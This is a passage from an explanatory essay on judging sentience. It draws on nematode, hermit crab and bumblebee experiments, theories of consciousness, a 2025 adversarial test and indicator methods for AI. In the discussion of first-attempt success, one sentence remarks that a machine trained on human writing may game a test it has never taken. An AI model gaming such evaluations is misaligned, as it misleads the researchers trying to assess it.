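| Nieder's task | A record of whether the square appeared, and a rule for each colour |
| Ben-Haim's task | A reflex towards any flash, and a learned rule that works only for longer ones |
| Birch's shared threshold | One memory that serves every task and admits only longer-lasting stimuli |
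| The mirror test with biting parasite | A camera, a model of its own body, and a learned link between a mark and damage |

Hampton makes a similar point about imaginary "zombie" machines, which could show almost any behaviour that people associate with consciousness. So no test in the table proves that a robot or an animal has experiences. Some tests can still be better evidence about animals than others. Spatial memory would be useful to almost any moving animal, whether or not it felt anything. It is less obvious why a bee without experience would lose several complex abilities at the same threshold and keep the simple ones.

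A robot built to pass one test would also usually fail a different one. Solving a new problem on the first attempt, as the bumblebees did when they recognised by touch a shape they had only seen, is better evidence than giving an answer practised thousands of times. First-attempt success is weaker evidence in a machine that has learned from human writing, since it may game even a test it has never taken.

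## Evidence from how the system works inside

A robot built to pass a test for animal feeling would work very differently inside from an animal that passes it, and researchers could see the difference by examining both. They have already traced one pain-like decision almost neuron by neuron in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons.

### A worm at a dangerous barrier

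In *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016) put ten worms inside a ring of concentrated fructose, which can dry a worm out and kill it. They placed two drops of diacetyl, whose smell usually leads worms to food, outside the ring. After 15 minutes, they counted the worms that had left.

About 30 per cent of the worms crossed the fructose barrier when there was no diacetyl, and 80 per cent crossed when there was diacetyl, which smells of food, on the other side. When the fructose was 50 per cent more concentrated, almost none crossed, even with diacetyl. But about half crossed this stronger barrier after an hour without food, and more did after five hours. The worms seem to weigh hunger and the prospect of food against the risk of injury.

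The circuit behind this is small. A pair of neurons called AWA detects diacetyl, and a pair called ASH detects the fructose. Both send signals through a few intermediate neurons to a third pair, RIM. The food signal makes RIM less active and the danger signal makes it more active. In simplified form:

RIM activity = (weight 1 × fructose signal) − (weight 2 × diacetyl signal)

When RIM is very active, the worm tends to back up and turn. When RIM is quiet, the worm tends to keep going.

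RIM also releases tyramine, a chemical that spreads to ASH and makes it more sensitive to fructose, so the danger signal strengthens itself over several minutes. Hunger weakens this loop by making RIM less active. Worms without the right tyramine receptor crossed the strong barrier readily even when well fed, and an hour without food made no difference. When the researchers added tyramine to the plate, hungry worms stayed inside the ring like fed ones. When they silenced RIM in fed worms, about half crossed, similar to worms that had gone an hour without food.

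Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the loop explains the whole effect of an hour's hunger, though longer hunger also works through pathways they did not identify. They built a computer model containing only AWA, ASH, RIM and two motor neurons, and adjusted it to match the behaviour of fed worms. The model then also reproduced the general pattern of behaviour in hungry worms.

The neurogeneticist Björn Brembs argues that the worm is a reason to be wary of all behavioural criteria for sentience, because once biologists know the circuit, the "trade-off" reduces to a single inhibitory synapse. Something similar may be true of a related task with a copper barrier, for which *Reliability of an interneuron response* reports that the ASH neurons have to inhibit another pair, AIA, through one type of channel.

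Even there, the same paper suggests that AIA combines signals from several sensory neurons. The description is too simple for the fructose ring, where hunger acts through a loop and RIM has no synapse onto ASH.

Brembs also worries that biologists will explain one behaviour after another in this way until no criterion is left. But finding a mechanism is not by itself evidence against feeling, as with the robot arm. The reason to doubt that the worm feels anything is that its mechanism contains so little.

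### Hermit crabs and bumblebees

A hermit crab lives in an empty snail shell, and leaving it is extremely risky. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments in which researchers gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells. In one, they made the shocks stronger until the crab left. Crabs left a preferred kind of shell at 17.7 volts on average, and a less preferred kind at 15.0.

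In another experiment, 95 per cent of shocked crabs left their shells in plain water, compared with 80 per cent when the water smelled of a harmless animal and 41 per cent when it smelled of a predator. A very concentrated harmless smell also kept crabs in their shells, so part of the effect may come from strong smells in general. After weaker shocks, crabs that had stayed in their shells moved into a new one sooner and inspected it less. Similar changes appeared even when the researchers waited a day before offering the new shell, long after any reflex would have ended.

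Elwood infers that the crabs make decisions and don't simply react by reflex. But the worm's behaviour also varies with costs and benefits, so a crab's reluctance to leave a good shell doesn't by itself show that it works differently from a worm. The amount of information crabs use is stronger evidence. According to Brown and Birch, a crab choosing a shell takes account of the shell's fit, weight and colour, and of rivals and the kinds of predator nearby. It can judge a shell by sight, touch or memory.

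Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested whether bees can make such a choice from memory. One pair of feeders held a 40 per cent sugar solution. A second pair held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group of bees. Different colours marked the two pairs. After the bees had used all four feeders at room temperature, the researchers heated the first pair to a harmful 55°C.

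When all the feeders held the same solution, heating the first pair reduced its share of the bees' feeds from 50 to 30 per cent. When the cool feeders held weaker solutions, the bees used the hot ones more. The strength of the alternative solution mattered more when the rich feeders were hot, but the evidence for this is modest. With 32 bees, a difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a hundred.

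Over the experiment, the average number of times a bee landed on a feeder without feeding fell from 2.45 to 1.09 per trip. This suggests that the bees had learned to choose by colour or position before they could taste the sugar or feel the heat. Brown and Birch describe a follow-up in which ten bees chose in the same pattern even though the feeders were empty. The worm, by contrast, responds to chemicals reaching it at that moment.

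### Why the mechanism matters

Brown and Birch argue that a nematode's success is no reason to abandon trade-offs as a test. Nobody can be certain that the worm feels nothing, and a crab or bee may produce similar behaviour in another way. What the worm shows is that the weight of the evidence depends on the mechanism. They suggest seven possibilities, which can also occur together:

| Mechanism | How it produces the trade-off | Does it involve feeling? |
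|---|---|---|
| Conscious deliberation | The animal considers its feelings along with other information | Yes |
| Competition between feelings | The animal feels, imagines or remembers several things at once, and their relative strength decides | Yes |
| Attention capture | Signals compete before reaching consciousness, and the animal feels only the winner | Yes |
| Habits learned through feeling | Earlier pains and pleasures have shaped the choice | Yes, during learning |
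| Unconscious capture | Unfelt states suppress one another, as hunger suppresses the danger signal in the worm | No |
| Habits learned without feeling | An unfelt reward signal has shaped the choice | No |
| Fixed rule | Evolution has built in a response that balances costs and benefits on average | No |

Some parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in caterpillars or aphids, seem to use a fixed rule to decide when to leave one patch of hosts for another. In some species the chance of leaving depends simply on how many hosts the wasp has met there. This rule produces behaviour close to the best compromise without the wasp having to compare anything.

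Attention capture is on the list because pain often makes careful choices harder. Someone who has just stubbed a toe may struggle to think about anything else. This is a problem for the idea that pleasure and pain exist to help animals compare different goods, since intense pain can distort the comparison. The effect could be tested in bees. If current pain captures a bee's attention more than remembered pain does, a bee already standing on a hot feeder should need more sugar to stay than a bee choosing from memory needs to land there. Brown and Birch warn that this wouldn't hold in every situation, because people sometimes accept more pain now to avoid dreading a smaller pain later.

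Farnsworth and Elwood (2023), in *Why it hurts*, propose a stricter criterion. They argue that an animal gains nothing from pain if it follows a rule of the form "in this state, do that", however complicated the rule, and that pain becomes useful when an animal predicts the results of several actions and chooses freely among them. Pain then makes avoiding injury a high priority without making it compulsory. They recommend testing animals in new situations, where a built-in rule might produce the wrong response.

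The proposal gives a good reason to look for prediction, but it doesn't explain why the priority has to be felt. A chess program also predicts the results of its moves and compares them on a single scale. Farnsworth and Elwood answer that a certain state of an animal's model of itself is what being in pain is like. That may be right, but it is a theory of experience that their experiments could not establish.

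Brown and Birch give more weight to trade-offs that draw on several senses, memory and a representation of the surroundings. They find none of the relevant features in nematodes and some in rats, iguanas, fish, hermit crabs and bees, though they call the evidence from those five far from conclusive.

### What four theories would look for

To explain why such features should accompany feeling, researchers need a theory of consciousness. Four influential theories each link consciousness to something other than learning.

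According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. In a severed cord, a researcher would look for information about the leg that many different systems can use at once. The known learning circuit uses its information mainly to control the leg. Bursts of activity spread across a whole neuron culture, but the culture has no known specialised systems to receive a broadcast. Cully's walking robot has a program that selects gaits but nothing resembling a workspace, though an engineer could build one. Birch mentions that other researchers have compared the Perceiver, a neural network design from DeepMind, to a global workspace.

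On higher-order theories, a state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. The cord registers the angle of the leg, but nobody has found anything in the cord or the culture that represents its own sensing. The robot is a harder case because it estimates how uncertain each predicted speed is, which is a simple form of confidence. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses a similar ability as its indicator for these theories, measuring how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A robot might score well on this measure while representing only the reliability of its gaits, and most higher-order theorists would want more than that.

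Recurrent processing theory ties consciousness to feedback from later stages of perception to earlier ones. Feedback in general is common. The worm has its tyramine loop, the spinal cord has feedback circuits, and cultured neurons form many loops among themselves. A supporter of the theory would have to say that the feedback must help build an organised perception, which none of these systems is known to have. Whether a robot with the right loops would qualify depends on how one reads the theory. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* lists recurrent processing among the biological theories, which identify consciousness with particular states or processes of the brain. Others treat recurrent processing as a computation that a machine could perform.

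Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a network's power to influence itself. Its measure, phi, is roughly the influence that would be lost by dividing the network at its weakest point. If signals travel only from input to output, phi is zero. A severed cord and a neuron culture both contain loops, so under the theory each might have some faint experience, much as Lewes thought the cord did. A culture's phi would depend on its connections and their state, whether or not it had ever played Pong. A robot's phi would depend on how its physical parts affect one another, so two machines running the same program could have different values. *AI and Consciousness* interprets the theory as implying that some current AI systems are already slightly conscious. The theory's leading supporters usually say that ordinary computer chips have very little integration, whatever program they run.

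### The 2025 test of two theories

Supporters of the workspace and integrated information theories joined neutral researchers to test the two theories against each other. Both sides agreed in advance on what would count as failure. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

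Integrated information theory predicted that visual areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Researchers found that the activity lasted that long, but the synchrony was only brief.

Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, although people noticed the picture disappear. From prefrontal activity, researchers could tell with about 70 per cent accuracy whether patients with implanted electrodes were looking at a face or an object, compared with more than 95 per cent from areas at the back of the brain. Prefrontal activity didn't show which face they saw, and only the magnetic recordings gave any sign of which way the face was turned.

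Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. The prefrontal results are also evidence against higher-order theories in which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of vision. Recurrent processing theory correctly predicts that this content is in visual areas, but many other theories predict the same, so the finding supports it only slightly.

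The experiment tested the theories' predictions about where and when consciousness arises in a human brain. It didn't directly test the underlying ideas of broadcasting and integration. A workspace theorist could respond to the results by moving the workspace to another part of the brain. A robot has no prefrontal cortex, so only the underlying ideas matter for robots, and the results provide little evidence about them. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to monkeys and mice.

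### Indicators for AI systems

Researchers can ask what each theory of consciousness would imply about a particular machine, even if no theory is generally accepted. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew up 14 "indicator properties" from several theories. Researchers check for these properties by examining a system's architecture rather than asking the system whether it is conscious. Butlin and colleagues concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. Their conclusion can't settle whether the systems of 2026 are conscious, because both the theories and the machines change.

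The report assumed computational functionalism, which *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) explains as the view that consciousness depends on performing the right kind of computations, whatever the system is made of. Butlin's group presented the latest version of the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). This version uses indicators to adjust confidence that a system is conscious, and allows researchers to derive new indicators from future theories. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), the group now argues that the method can also accommodate theories that reject computational functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds theories based on physical causal structure, living organisms and particular materials.

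*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) turns a similar approach into numbers. Experts estimate how likely it is that a system has each of 206 indicators. The model then calculates how probable consciousness is on each of several "stances", or views about what consciousness requires, and averages the results:

overall probability = (weight of stance 1 × probability on stance 1) + (weight of stance 2 × probability on stance 2) + …

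Suppose someone gives a workspace view a weight of 0.4 and a biological view a weight of 0.6, and that a machine has a 0.5 probability of subjective experience under the workspace view and 0.01 under the biological view. The overall probability is 0.206. If the weights are reversed, it rises to 0.304, although nothing about the machine has changed. The calculation makes disagreements explicit, but inspecting the machine cannot determine how much weight each theory deserves.

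Indicators can also be too easy to satisfy. A programmer could write a small program with a few modules and a shared message board, but few workspace theorists would call it conscious. Birch recommends looking for such features in systems whose designers did not deliberately include them. If an AI system developed something like a workspace during training, Birch would treat it as a sentience candidate. This approach excludes features built in merely to meet a criterion, but researchers would still need to recognise a workspace in a very large network.

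### Whether experience needs a living body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that computation is enough for subjective experience. Seth thinks the brain's most basic task is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that emotions are closely tied to how well that regulation is going. A living body has to keep regulating and rebuilding itself or it dies, whereas a computer can be switched off and restarted. Seth also argues that a brain's activity can't be cleanly separated from the cells that carry it out, the way a program can be separated from the computer that runs it. A simulated brain might feel nothing, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

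This view rules out experience in the robots described so far, but not in the severed cord or the cultured neurons, which consist of living cells. It does give a reason to doubt that the culture feels anything, since equipment keeps the cells alive and they have no body to regulate. The cord is still part of a living animal and helps to control organs such as the bladder, so Seth would need another reason to deny that it feels anything.

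Functionalists reply that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, even though a simulated storm isn't wet, and that experience might be more like calculation than like rain. They also imagine a surgeon replacing someone's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The person would keep saying that everything felt normal, so they argue it would be strange if experience had faded. A defender of the biological view can answer that no device could do everything a neuron does without being alive, or that the person's reports would become false.

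Another reply is that self-regulation matters but does not require living cells. On this view, a machine that had to protect and repair a fragile body might qualify. The requirement would have to be stated exactly, because Grey Walter's robot tortoise already returned to its hutch when its battery ran low.

### Revising the markers

Tim Bayne and colleagues propose an "iterative natural kind strategy" for making progress without first choosing a theory of consciousness. It treats consciousness like gold, which people could recognise before they understood it. They first identified gold by its colour and weight, and only later learned that it is an element with a particular kind of atom. They could then test for that atom, as Lewes's opponents could have done with his Californian nugget, and find out which of the old tests had been reliable and which yellow metals had never been gold.

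Researchers would start with markers that seem plausible and test many species for as many of them as they can. As Brown and Birch describe it, researchers would then check whether species that pass tests A, B and C also tend to pass test D. If so, they would look for a mechanism that explains the cluster. A marker that appears without the others, or that turns out to have a much simpler explanation, would count for less or need a stricter definition. Because of the nematode, Brown and Birch have already narrowed the marker from any trade-off to trade-offs with certain mechanisms.

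As with the criteria for crabs and octopuses, a cluster might only reflect how complex a nervous system is. The strategy works better when researchers can connect the cluster to conscious and unconscious processing in people, as Birch proposes to do with experiments on bees. Brown and Birch expect this to be difficult for trade-offs, because nobody has a reliable way to separate felt from unfelt emotional states.

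A marker of consciousness in people may not be one in very different systems. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, discusses the "global effect", a brain response to a break in a longer pattern of stimuli. Its author has used this response as evidence about when consciousness begins in human development, but says that finding it in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness. The essay suggests that researchers need a principled account of which systems each marker applies to. If that account requires a theory of consciousness, using markers can postpone choosing between theories but can't avoid it.

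### A lower standard for precaution

Governments and laboratories have to decide how to treat animals long before this work is finished. Birch's category of sentience candidates is meant for these decisions, so including an animal takes less evidence than believing it is sentient. Its sentience has to be a realistic possibility, but doesn't have to be more likely than not.

By this standard, adult insects, octopuses and most of the familiar crabs and lobsters are candidates. This means that decisions that might make them suffer should take account of that risk, and that any precautions should be proportionate to it. It doesn't give them the same protection as people or forbid anyone to use them. Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens to judge what is proportionate, because the answer depends on values as well as science. Proposals for the panels to consider include a ban on boiling candidates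 alive without stunning them first and a licensing scheme for insect farms.

Nematodes are only investigation priorities. Their simple circuit for crossing a barrier is a reason to doubt that they feel anything. But Brown and Birch note that the worms may be able to learn about places, which would suggest that they do more than add up attractive and repellent signals. More evidence of that kind could make them sentience candidates, even if most biologists still thought they probably felt nothing.
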